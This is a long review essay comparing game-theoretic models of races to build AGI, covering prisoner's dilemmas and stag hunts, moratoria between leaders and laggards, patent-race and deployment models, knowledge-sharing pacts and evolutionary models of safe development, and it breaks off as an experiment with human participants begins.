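Restraint may mean developing AGI more carefully rather than not at all. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, assumes that exactly one of two countries will get AGI. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first country to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both also lose an amount c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

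Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of coming first. If only one accelerates, the careful country comes first with probability x, less than one half. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game has the two equilibria of a stag hunt, and Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game.

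For example, let A = 12, B = 4 and x = 0.2. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 0.3 × (12 − 4) = 2.4. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is 2 and a stag hunt if c is 3. In the stag hunt, a country should stay careful only if it is more than 80 percent (2.4/3) sure that its rival will.

In this model, the fear of losing can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. At c = 3, this happens if B falls from 4 to 1, which makes accelerating worth 3.3. Even if both countries are careful, one wins and the other loses, so each has a reason to improve its odds. A pause that prevents anyone from building AGI removes this reason, but an agreement to build it slowly does not.

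RAND's second version takes place over time. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, and both countries then collect a return on their existing AI. If the countries stick to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c)

is less than the extra return per round from careful development, compared with accelerating against a careful rival. With c = 2 and p = 0.9, careful development needs to earn only about 0.04 more per round to make restraint stable, even though the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. Customers who pay more for reliable systems might provide such a return.

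Income along the way can also undermine cooperation. At c = 3 the one-round game is a stag hunt, but restraint stops being stable if accelerating earns more than about 0.07 extra per round. A company that releases its model first may well take customers from a more careful rival. Abraham and colleagues don't estimate the returns, so their result shows only that income along the way can support cooperation.

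Repeated play also allows retaliation. Suppose both countries stay careful until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. With c = 2, p = 0.9 and no returns along the way, a country that accelerates forever against a rival that never responds expects 8.4, compared with 8 from mutual care. If the rival responds in the next round, the first country to accelerate expects about 6.2, because its advantage lasts only one round and it then faces the dangers of a race it could have avoided. With these numbers, accelerating first is better than mutual care only if AGI has more than a five-in-six chance of arriving before the rival responds.

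Ash points out that a state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but if AGI takes effect as soon as somebody builds it, a rival that discovers the project too late cannot retaliate. Whether the rival can retaliate therefore depends on how long before AGI is completed it would notice the project.

### A moratorium between a leader and a laggard

Equal rivals are a special case, and the leader in a race may see a pause differently from the state behind it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines this with four variables: the capability gap Δ, the technological uncertainty σ, the winner's advantage from the first section (written a here because W already means the value of winning), and C, the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the value of a safe win.

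A state that pauses takes every precaution. A state that races causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time if it wins, a figure that the paper picks from a wide range of expert estimates. If the rival pauses, a state should also pause when

C ≥ (a/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × r − 1,

where r is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. A stronger rival makes racing more tempting, because there is more of the prize to take from it. If the rival races, the threshold is usually higher:

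C ≥ (0.85a/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × r − 1.

For a winner-take-all race with a = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these ranges of C:

| Capability gap Δ | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

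Evenly matched rivals need to trust each other to pause over a wide range of costs. When one player is far ahead, the difficulty is getting the laggard to pause. The leader can pause and probably still win, but the laggard sees the leader's pause as a chance to overtake. The leader's offer to pause may therefore fail even if it is sincere.

A smaller prize and greater uncertainty both make a pause easier. For level rivals, reducing a to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

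The paper calls the careful option a moratorium, but in its equations a pausing state still competes. When both states pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence, and a state that pauses against an equally capable racing rival wins 18 percent of the time at σ = 0.1. Pausing can therefore be the best reply to a race, because the pausing state might win safely, which it couldn't do if it had stopped work. In the August 2026 post, pausing is never the best reply to a race while q is below 1. The paper's model also assumes that a pausing state's system is perfectly safe, so it probably overstates what a pause would achieve.

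The paper also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a moratorium more likely. Its evidence includes the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and the network of AI safety institutes agreed in Seoul in 2024. These show concern, but not what any government would give up to avoid a disaster. Later signs from Washington weaken this argument. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It is also relevant that two of the moratorium paper's seven contributors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

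### Racing without a reason to race

Companies and states are racing, but that doesn't prove that racing serves them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this is a poor reason for a city to pull in the biggest horse.

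She thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify endangering others and giving up on coordination. Both justifications assume that rivals have an incentive to race and therefore cannot be persuaded not to. If rivals are only mistaken about their incentives, someone could try to correct them.

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, had already used simple games to make this case. In her arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player with more weapons takes all ten units of the other's property. Building is always the better choice. In her "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so nobody has a reason to build, whatever the other player does. She then averages the two games, so that building causes a disaster half the time, and the result is a stag hunt. A player that builds alone expects −1, a player that pauses while the other builds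 expects −10, and two builders expect −6 each.

Grace's numbers are less favourable to a pause than they may seem. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma only when the chance of disaster reaches 45 percent, because she assumes that losing everything is only about as bad as taking everything is good. At 50 percent, a player should pause only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the other will pause too. She says that the parameters are made up and uses them only to show that an arms race isn't the obvious model.

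Another of her examples involves a rival that is certain to race. Unsafe AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking the world into a mediocre state. The rival is also a slightly worse winner because it would waste a safe AGI 5 percent of the time. A player that puts everything into safety gives up its even chance of winning, but half of its safety work also benefits the rival. In Grace's model, the player should still choose safety. Doing so removes roughly seven percentage points of risk and loses roughly two and a half by letting the rival win every time instead of half the time.

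This result depends on the rival using the research. If the rival used none of it, the player would give up the race without changing the risk. Grace has an imaginary opponent raise this objection, along with the worry that the rival's values are worse. She concludes only that the answer depends on the numbers.

Grace also doubts that coordination always needs a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because people know it would do them no good. Many countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic enhancement, even without an explicit agreement and though these might make them more competitive. This shows that governments can decline a useful technology, but neither technology promised a quick victory over a rival, so the temptation was much smaller than in a race to AGI.

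### Accepting the prize and rejecting the race

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against racing while accepting that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that states understand this and care above all about survival. The paper derives three dangers from these assumptions. First, a rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy may go to war before that happens. Second, a system that can defeat a great power's armed forces also threatens its owner's survival if it escapes control. Third, the few people who control the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

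Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, both states get 10 if they pause and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should pause if it is even slightly more than 11 percent sure that its rival will too. They infer that a pause would not require near-perfect verification. However, the 11 percent threshold depends on the illustrative payoffs, which make a mutual pause five times as good as racing alone.

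This result depends heavily on the assumption about survival. If a state wants only to be safe, winning gives it nothing that a reliable mutual pause wouldn't, so W and q* are both zero. Any risk of losing control then makes the game a stag hunt. But a state that wants to dominate others values winning highly, and so may a leader who would personally control the system, even though such concentrated power endangers citizens.

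Even a state that cares only about survival may refuse to pause. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build the system, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would do the same.

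In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in stages. At first, a lone racer gets 4, two states that pause get 3 each, two racers get 2 each and a lone pauser gets 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of its catastrophic risks, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Next they lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, because winning may not bring a decisive advantage. Racing is still never worse than pausing, and it is better if the rival races.

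Only the last step changes the game, when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the dangers. The conclusion therefore depends on how well cooperation would work, which advocates of racing doubt. It would have been more direct to count the risk of disaster against the lone racer as well, as the August 2026 post does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs, which is enough to identify a stag hunt but not to show how much trust it requires.

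Their argument about safety research is stronger. A test that finds a dangerous system is useful only if its developer can then stop, which is hard in a race. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. In the post's terms, racing increases q as well as exposing a state to it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that racing can persuade a rival to race. This is a serious concern in a stag hunt, because each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. They take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race, and they don't think any rival is certain to. With Rendall and other colleagues, they wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Critics of a moratorium point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced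 a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. A company's roadmap is not a national programme, but an anxious government might start racing before it knows whether China has one.

### Low estimates of risk and hidden projects

The best reply to all these papers is that leaders may think q is low, and that nobody may be able to verify that the other side has paused. Either would be enough to prevent a pause.

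The post cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk as putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch point q* is exactly 10 percent, and at that level of risk a pause requires near-certainty that the rival will pause too. If a disaster is 99 times as bad, q* falls to 1 percent, and a 10 percent risk strongly favours a pause. Governments may not share these company heads' views. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it.

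One leader who thinks the risk is low is enough to start a race. Suppose that, in the example with D = −9, one leader believes q is 5 percent and the other believes it is 20 percent. The first will race whatever the second does. The second, knowing this, will race too, despite preferring a mutual pause. RAND's model excludes this case because it assumes both countries have the same view of the risks, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge.

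A leader may also trust its own engineers more than its rival's. If it thinks its own system has a 5 percent chance of escaping control and the rival's has a 50 percent chance, racing looks like a safety measure. Both leaders can believe this at the same time. Models with a single q leave out this belief, which may be one of the most common reasons for racing.

Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about checking compliance. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and to look different from most civilian AI. They concede this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. Gradual progress creates a further difficulty, because if companies keep training larger general-purpose models for ordinary customers, inspectors may find it hard to tell which one is the forbidden project.

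Imperfect inspections can still help. Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to pause or to cheat, and inspectors would catch cheating 60 percent of the time without raising false alarms. If they find nothing, the state's confidence that its rival is pausing rises from 50 to 71 percent. That is just enough for a pause at q = 20 percent and L = −5. At q = 11 percent, the inspectors would have to catch cheating about 96 percent of the time. Verification must therefore be better when leaders believe the technology is less dangerous.

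Penalties could help where inspections alone cannot. At q = 5 percent in the post's example, a lone racer gains 0.5, so a guaranteed penalty of more than 0.5 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions, which would have to take effect before the cheating state finished, because a state with a decisive advantage could ignore them.

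### The six questions for two-player games

The winner gets W or A, depending on the model, and the runner-up gets L or B. Each payoff is a single number that covers both markets and war. RAND's payoffs also combine building AGI with spreading it through an economy, although Abraham and colleagues note that the United States may be concentrating on building it and China on spreading it.

The August 2026 post assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so a lead is decisive by definition. It also assumes that neither side can stop the other before that point. Games in which a state can also sabotage its rival have different equilibria, because a state that expects to lose has an option besides racing or waiting.

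Players benefit from intermediate steps toward AGI only in the RAND version of the game that is played over time. How these benefits affect cooperation depends on whether careful or hurried development brings more of them.

Accidents harm everyone, including a state that paused, so a state that is sure its rival will race usually does better by racing too. The post's author points out in a comment that this can change if the loser's system may also cause a disaster. A second racer then adds to the danger, and if the risk is high enough, each state should pause whatever the other does.

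The players know the payoffs but not each other's choices, except in RAND's repeated game. They also know who is ahead and by how much. A state that wrongly believed it was behind might refuse a pause it would have accepted had it known its true position.

In a stag hunt, two governments can agree to pause, and the agreement needs inspection more than force. But they can still race for years, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium. To leave it, both would have to pause at nearly the same time, and each would first want evidence that the other would pause too.

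## Races in stages: when to deploy a technology that is still unsafe

In most of the games described so far, each side chooses once. Developers in a real race can see roughly how far they and their rivals have got, and they can respond by spending more, giving up, waiting, or releasing a system they don't yet understand. Economists began to study races of this kind in the 1980s, in models of firms competing for a patent.

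### When a follower gives up

Only the first firm to make a discovery gets the patent, so a firm that expects to come second has little reason to spend anything. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can, under some conditions, keep its rivals out altogether. This depends on whether a firm with a longer expected time to discovery can leapfrog the leader. In a 1987 analysis of a race with uncertain progress, the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort increases as the gap closes.

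A race of two steps shows why. The first firm to complete both steps wins 100. One firm completes a step at a time, and each firm's chance of being that firm equals its share of what the two spend on the step. If one spends 30 and the other 10, the first has a 75 percent chance. Working backwards from the finish gives these equilibrium amounts:

| Position | First firm spends | Second firm spends | Total |
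|---|---|---|---|
| Level, two steps left each | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| First firm one step ahead | 14.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| Level, one step left each | 25 | 25 | 50 |

When the firms are level with one step left, each spends 25 for an even chance at 100, so the position is worth 25 to each. If one firm is a step behind, the most it can gain from the next step is that level position, worth 25. The leader gets 100 if it finishes and a position worth 25 if its rival draws level, so it has 75 at stake. It therefore spends three times as much as the follower and has a three in four chance of completing the next step first.

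The follower still expects a profit of about 1.6. If just staying in the race costs each firm 2 per step, that profit becomes a loss and the follower quits, so a one-step lead decides the race. Both firms can foresee this, so each spends 24.5 on the first step, as if it were the last.

The chance to leapfrog the leader keeps the follower in the race. If half of the follower's successes take it straight to the finish, it spends about 15 when behind instead of 4.7, and the leader has to spend 21 instead of 14. In AI, a follower might jump ahead by finding a better method, or catch up by copying the leader's.

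In 1999 the political scientist Vally Koubi studied races between states for better military technology. A state may have more reason than a firm to keep going, because dropping out doesn't protect it from the winner. Suppose the loser's payoff is -100 instead of 0. The amount at stake doubles, and so does what a follower can expect to gain by continuing. The follower now stays in, even though each step reduces its payoff by 2 and it has only about one chance in eight of winning. The theory of patent races therefore predicts that a clear lead will calm a commercial race, but it gives less reason to expect this in a military one.

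### A laggard that would rather gamble than lose

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that can deploy a technology before they understand its risks. In a patent race model, by contrast, there are no accidents, and the follower can choose only how much to spend.

Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3. In every round, the states see each other's levels, then simultaneously choose whether to deploy and how capable a version to use, up to their own level. A more capable version is more likely to win the race, but a state is more likely to cause a disaster if it deploys at its own level than one level below. A deployment can also fail harmlessly. If nobody wins and there is no disaster, each state has some chance of reaching the next level. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology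 and can no longer cause a disaster.

If both deploy, the one with the more capable version gets the first chance to end the race. If the versions are equally capable, the order is random. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, as in the 2013 model. A disaster gives both −1.

Suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and learning is slow enough to ignore. The leader deploys a level-1 version, which it understands well. Each time this version gets a chance, it wins 48 percent of the time, causes a disaster 2 percent of the time and otherwise fails harmlessly. The laggard's level-1 version wins 30 percent of the time and causes a disaster 20 percent of the time.

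If the laggard holds back, the leader eventually ends the race with a 4 percent chance of disaster, so the laggard's expected payoff is −(0.04 + 0.96e). If the laggard ends the race by deploying, it has a 40 percent chance of disaster and a 60 percent chance of winning, so its expected payoff is −0.40. It therefore prefers to deploy when e is greater than 0.375.

At e = 0.3 the laggard does not deploy, and the risk of disaster is 4 percent. At e = 0.4 it deploys, and the two states are then equally likely to end the race, which raises the risk to 22 percent. If the laggard caught up, it could deploy the same version as carefully as the leader does, and the risk would fall back to 4 percent.

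The laggard's capability matters as well as its enmity. If a level-1 version ended the race only 30 percent of the time it got a chance, with the same risks of disaster, the laggard would deploy only when e was above 0.64. Stafford and colleagues prove a general result about the product of enmity and the chance that a level-1 version ends the race, whether by winning or by causing a disaster. It holds if cautious deployment is safe enough, deployment at the limit of knowledge is moderately risky, and learning is either very slow or very fast:

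- If the product is at most twice the risk of a cautious deployment, neither state deploys until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.
- Up to a further threshold, the laggard waits until it catches up. A level race is then more dangerous than one with a clear leader.
- Above that threshold, the laggard deploys while it is still behind, and a level race is safer.

The states move simultaneously, so these are conditions for the laggard to deploy at all, not to deploy before the leader. In the cases the paper illustrates, the leader deploys too.

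In one of the paper's illustrations, a laggard with high enough enmity deploys even though doing so causes a disaster 11 percent of the time and can win less than 4 percent of the time. This is the opposite of the 2013 model with public information, where teams were reckless when the race was close. Teams in that model couldn't wait to learn more, and the smallest lead was enough to win.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also implies that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both states deploy at the limit of their knowledge throughout the race if doing so carries a risk below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits until it catches up. Above 20 percent, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both use the more cautious version. Research that cut the risk of each deployment from 21 to 16 percent would therefore raise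 the overall risk of disaster. Reducing the risk further would help, because the states would already be deploying their riskiest versions. Safety research is more likely to backfire when enmity is low, since bitter rivals would have deployed anyway.

These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium when there are several, so states that fail to coordinate could end up in a more dangerous one. Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should help a desperate laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They think it may be better to reduce the enmity between the rivals, which never increases the risk in their model. Helping a laggard can easily increase the risk, because a state that was too weak to gamble may become just strong enough to do so.

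### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

In that model, neither state earns anything until the race ends. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, assume instead that every discovery brings in income as soon as it is made, and ask whether a leader could share some of its discoveries in return for a laggard leaving the race. They take the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries give up nuclear weapons and get help with civilian nuclear power.

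In each round, two states decide whether to do research, which lowers a state's payoff by 1. Research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that hurts both states. A state receives the full value of a discovery that only it has, and half the value of one that both have. Any discovery by the leading state may be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then receives a benefit in every later round, and the loser receives a penalty.

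Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard something older, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the pact, both return to the equilibrium they would have played without it, which may be a race to the end. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, while the laggard gets a growing income without paying for research. Accidents are also fewer because only one state is experimenting.

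The gaps for which such a pact holds depend on the value of ordinary discoveries:

- If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a large enough gap prevents a race. The laggard accepts a pact or gives up without one.
- If they are worth more, the gap may have to be neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is too close would rather try to win, and a leader that is too far ahead would rather keep its discoveries to itself.
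- If they are worth too much, no gap will do.

In one example of the middle case, the pact holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one the laggard breaks it, and at three or more the leader does. At these larger gaps, the leader loses more by sharing than by refusing. Each discovery it shares lowers its payoff by 0.45 per round forever, or about 8.6 in present value at the example's discount rate. If it refuses, the laggard resumes research, and the extra accidents lower the leader's payoff by less than 3. The leader therefore keeps the pact only if it seriously fears losing the race.

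If the penalty for losing the race falls from 4 per round to 1, the pact fails at every gap, because the leader no longer has enough to fear from losing. High stakes can therefore help sustain the pact, although they make restraint harder in other models.

If the leader paid the laggard in cash instead of sharing discoveries, the gap between them would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresees this may never accept. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which a pact survives even though the leader cannot detect the laggard's secret research, or the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries.

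Their historical evidence is mixed. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Several countries close to having the bomb objected to the first American and Soviet draft of the treaty, and its sponsors then added guarantees of access to civilian technology. The historian Dane Swango disputes the view that the treaty was a trade of this kind, and some studies find that countries with civilian help are more likely to seek weapons. The nuclear powers also already had the bomb, whereas in the AI version the laggard must promise to let its rival win a prize that nobody has yet. That would be hard for a government that fears conquest to accept. Even a willing government would need to measure the gap accurately, since in the example an error of one discovery is enough to break the pact.

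### Does a shared ruin drop out of the decision?

In the most pessimistic of these models, either of two states has the option to deploy the technology. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first issued in December 2025, argues that a disaster that would hurt both states equally does not deter them, however large it is.

Let V be the value of the AI system, π the probability that it is aligned with its owner's goals, D the cost of ruin to each state, I the cost of deploying, and S the share of the value that goes to the follower. The leader's payoff is

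(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The follower pays no deployment cost, but suffers the same expected ruin. Subtracting its payoff from the leader's gives

(1 − 2S)πV − I.

D has disappeared. A state prefers leading to following whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), and this threshold is the same for a minor accident as for human extinction. But a state that compared deployment with a world in which nobody deploys would need a much larger V, namely

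(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. In this range, a state expects to lose by deploying but would still rather deploy than let its rival do so.

Tan assumes that S is close to zero. The subtraction removes D whatever S is, so that part of the result does not depend on a winner-take-all prize. The size of the suicide region does depend on S, but less than one might expect. With I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 20, the thresholds are:

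| Follower's share S | V above which leading beats following | V above which leading beats no deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| 4/9 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

Giving the follower 30 percent makes the region slightly wider, because the leader's smaller prize also raises the second threshold. The region closes only when the follower gets 4/9 of the value. In general, it closes at

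S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D),

which approaches one half as the expected ruin grows. With D = 5 instead of 20, a third would be enough.

The result is more sensitive to other assumptions, most importantly that somebody will deploy. Suppose that S = 0 and V = 4 in the example. Leading is worth −1.8 and following is worth −4, but if neither state deploys, both get 0. If both try to deploy and each is equally likely to go first, each expects −2.9. This is a stag hunt, and a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back too is above 38 percent.

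The suicide region is thus the range in which a mutual pause is an equilibrium. For V between 6.3 and 11.3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A larger D widens the suicide region, as Tan proves, but it does so by turning prisoner's dilemmas into stag hunts. At V = 8, for example, doubling D from 20 to 40 makes a mutual pause an equilibrium.

This matters for Tan's claim about "warning shots", accidents serious enough to show the danger without ending the race. He expects them to change little unless governments respond by changing the payoffs. That is right if each state is sure that its rival will deploy, which is how he distinguishes his model from RAND's game, where the players can still choose restraint. If some trust remains, a warning shot could make a pause possible. Tan also assumes that alignment improves with research time, but his thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment and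 omit what both states would gain by waiting another year.

The ruin also cancels out only if it is equally likely whichever state deploys. A state that thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70 percent expects to lose 2 more if the rival deploys first than if it does so itself. That is more than the deployment cost of 1, so it would deploy even a worthless system to keep the rival from deploying. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and it grows with D. If the state thought its own system was less likely to be aligned than its rival's, D would deter it from deploying.

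A follower could also do worse than S = 0. Tan writes that the second mover would lose its sovereignty, but in the model the follower's payoff cannot fall below zero when the system is aligned. If defeat lowered that payoff by 5, a state would prefer leading to following at any V, even zero.

Tan's two proposed remedies are the windfall clause, which raises S, and a deposit that a developer would forfeit for deploying without a safety certificate. In a winner-take-all race, the deposit would have to be 2D to make the developer take into account the ruin of both states, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold for deployment.

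In his account, better monitoring can let a leader be careful if it shows that the leader's rival is years away from finishing. But a laggard that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system, much like the laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

### Which steps pay, and the other five questions

| | Patent race | Deploy or wait | Knowledge pact | Suicide region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
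| What does the runner-up get? | Nothing | −e, against 0 for the winner | Income from ordinary AI, less the cost of losing | A share S |
| Can the leader stop a rival? | Only by discouraging it | Only by winning | It can buy restraint | Only by deploying first |
| Do intermediate steps pay? | No | No | Yes, in every round | No |
| Who bears an accident? | There are none | Both | Both | Both |
| What do the players know? | Who is ahead | Each other's level | Levels and research, unless hidden | Everything, in the basic version |
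| Can they make an agreement? | No | No | Yes, and it enforces itself | Only with outside enforcement |

Intermediate income changes the behaviour of followers first. In the two-step race, a follower one step behind quit when staying in cost 2 per step. If each completed step also paid 10 to the firm that completed it, the follower would stay. The knowledge pact model shows the same effect in the example where only a gap of two works. A discovery there is worth so much that a laggard without a pact would keep doing research even with no chance of catching up. A developer that sells useful AI on the way to AGI therefore has no natural point at which to give up, and a leader can't count on discouraging it.

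The same income gives the two sides something to trade before the race ends. In the models without it, a leader that wants restraint has nothing to hand over until it has won, so its rival must trust the leader to compensate it afterwards. A leader with a stock of useful discoveries can compensate its rival in instalments, and the rival can stop cooperating as soon as one fails to arrive.

The models also differ in how they treat accidents. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* and in Tan's model, a disaster ends the race, so nobody learns from it. Accidents in the knowledge pact are smaller and can happen in any round, but neither state revises its view of the danger afterwards. Stafford and colleagues also consider accidents that mainly hurt the state that deployed the technology. For example, aviation accidents on American soil killed over 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the American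 military moved quickly from biplanes to jets. Their main findings still hold for such accidents, which suggests that a state can race recklessly even when it bears all the harm from its own accidents.

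## Repeated races played by people and by language models

Most of the models so far assume that developers calculate their best move. Evolutionary game theory assumes instead that they imitate whoever is doing well. Han, Pereira and colleagues use this approach in *To regulate or not* (2019) to study when careful development spreads through a population of competing teams. Researchers later ran a version of their game as an experiment, first with people as the players and then with language models.

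### When safe play spreads

In the model, two teams race to complete W development steps. In each round, a team plays either SAFE, which has a cost and moves it forward one step, or UNSAFE, which has no cost and moves it forward s steps (s > 1). The teams split a fixed market benefit every round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a final prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that always plays UNSAFE loses everything with probability p, and a team that plays UNSAFE half the time has half that risk.

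Some teams always play safe and some always play unsafe. Others, called conditionally safe, start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Occasionally a team compares its results with another's, and the better the other has done, the more likely the team is to adopt its strategy.

Suppose the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 steps and s is 1.5. Market income is then small enough to ignore. Two safe teams each earn 50 per round. Two unsafe teams finish sooner, so each earns 75(1 − p) per round, where p is the probability of a setback. If an unsafe team races a safe one, the unsafe team earns 150(1 − p) per round and the safe team earns almost nothing.

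Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1/3. But safe play has the advantage in spreading only if it earns more in a population split evenly between the two strategies. A safe team there averages 25 and an unsafe team 112.5(1 − p), so p must be above 0.78. In general, the two thresholds for a short race are

1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

Between the lower and upper thresholds, teams drift into unsafe play even though they would all earn more by playing safe. With five teams instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe team that wins the prize.

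Below the lower threshold, Han and colleagues count unsafe development as better for everyone because they measure success per round, and faster teams win the same prize in fewer rounds. This makes sense for firms that go straight into another race. For a prize that can be won only once, such as AGI, total winnings seem a better measure. By that measure, two safe teams would do better than two unsafe ones at almost any level of risk, and safe play would have the advantage above p = 2/3, however much faster unsafe development was.

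In a very long race, the prize hardly matters, and teams earn almost all their payoff from the market. Suppose the market benefit is 4 per round and safety costs 1. Before any setback, two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. If only one team plays safe, it earns 0.6 and the unsafe team earns 2.4. If nobody monitors the teams, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones only when the probability of a setback, p, is above 0.5. But conditionally safe play has the advantage over unsafe play when p is above 0.25, because an unsafe team can exploit it for only one round and the formula exempts a team from setbacks if it plays unsafe only in reply.

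Han and colleagues infer that governments may need to encourage risk-taking in long races, when p lies between these values. However, they measure social welfare by the average payoff of the teams, which leaves out customers and bystanders whom a faulty system might harm.

The model also covers accidents that hurt the rival. In a short race this changes neither threshold, since a safe team that loses the race has very little for an accident to take away. In a long race, if an accident wipes out both teams' earnings, the threshold for conditionally safe play rises from 0.25 to 0.5, because care gives a team less protection. Even then, a disaster takes away only what the teams have earned, so the model doesn't include a catastrophe that leaves everyone worse off than before the race.

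### Unequal networks

In the 2019 model, every team is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places up to about a thousand teams on networks, where each competes only with its neighbours. If every team has four neighbours, the results barely change. If most teams have a few neighbours and a handful of hubs have many, unsafe play becomes much less common in short races, though it doesn't disappear.

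This seems to happen because hubs take part in more races and add up the winnings, which makes other teams more likely to imitate them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each team's winnings by its number of neighbours, most of the effect vanishes.

They then make some of the hubs always play safe. In a long race, one such team in a thousand, placed at the largest hub, is usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where unsafe play would have had a higher payoff. A short race requires more such teams. This suggests that a regulator could concentrate on a few influential firms. But only a handful of developers are close to building AGI, and they may have little interest in copying a careful rival that is losing.

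### An experiment with a £2 prize

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a version of the game on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices and on luck. Each played a company in a race against one anonymous stranger.

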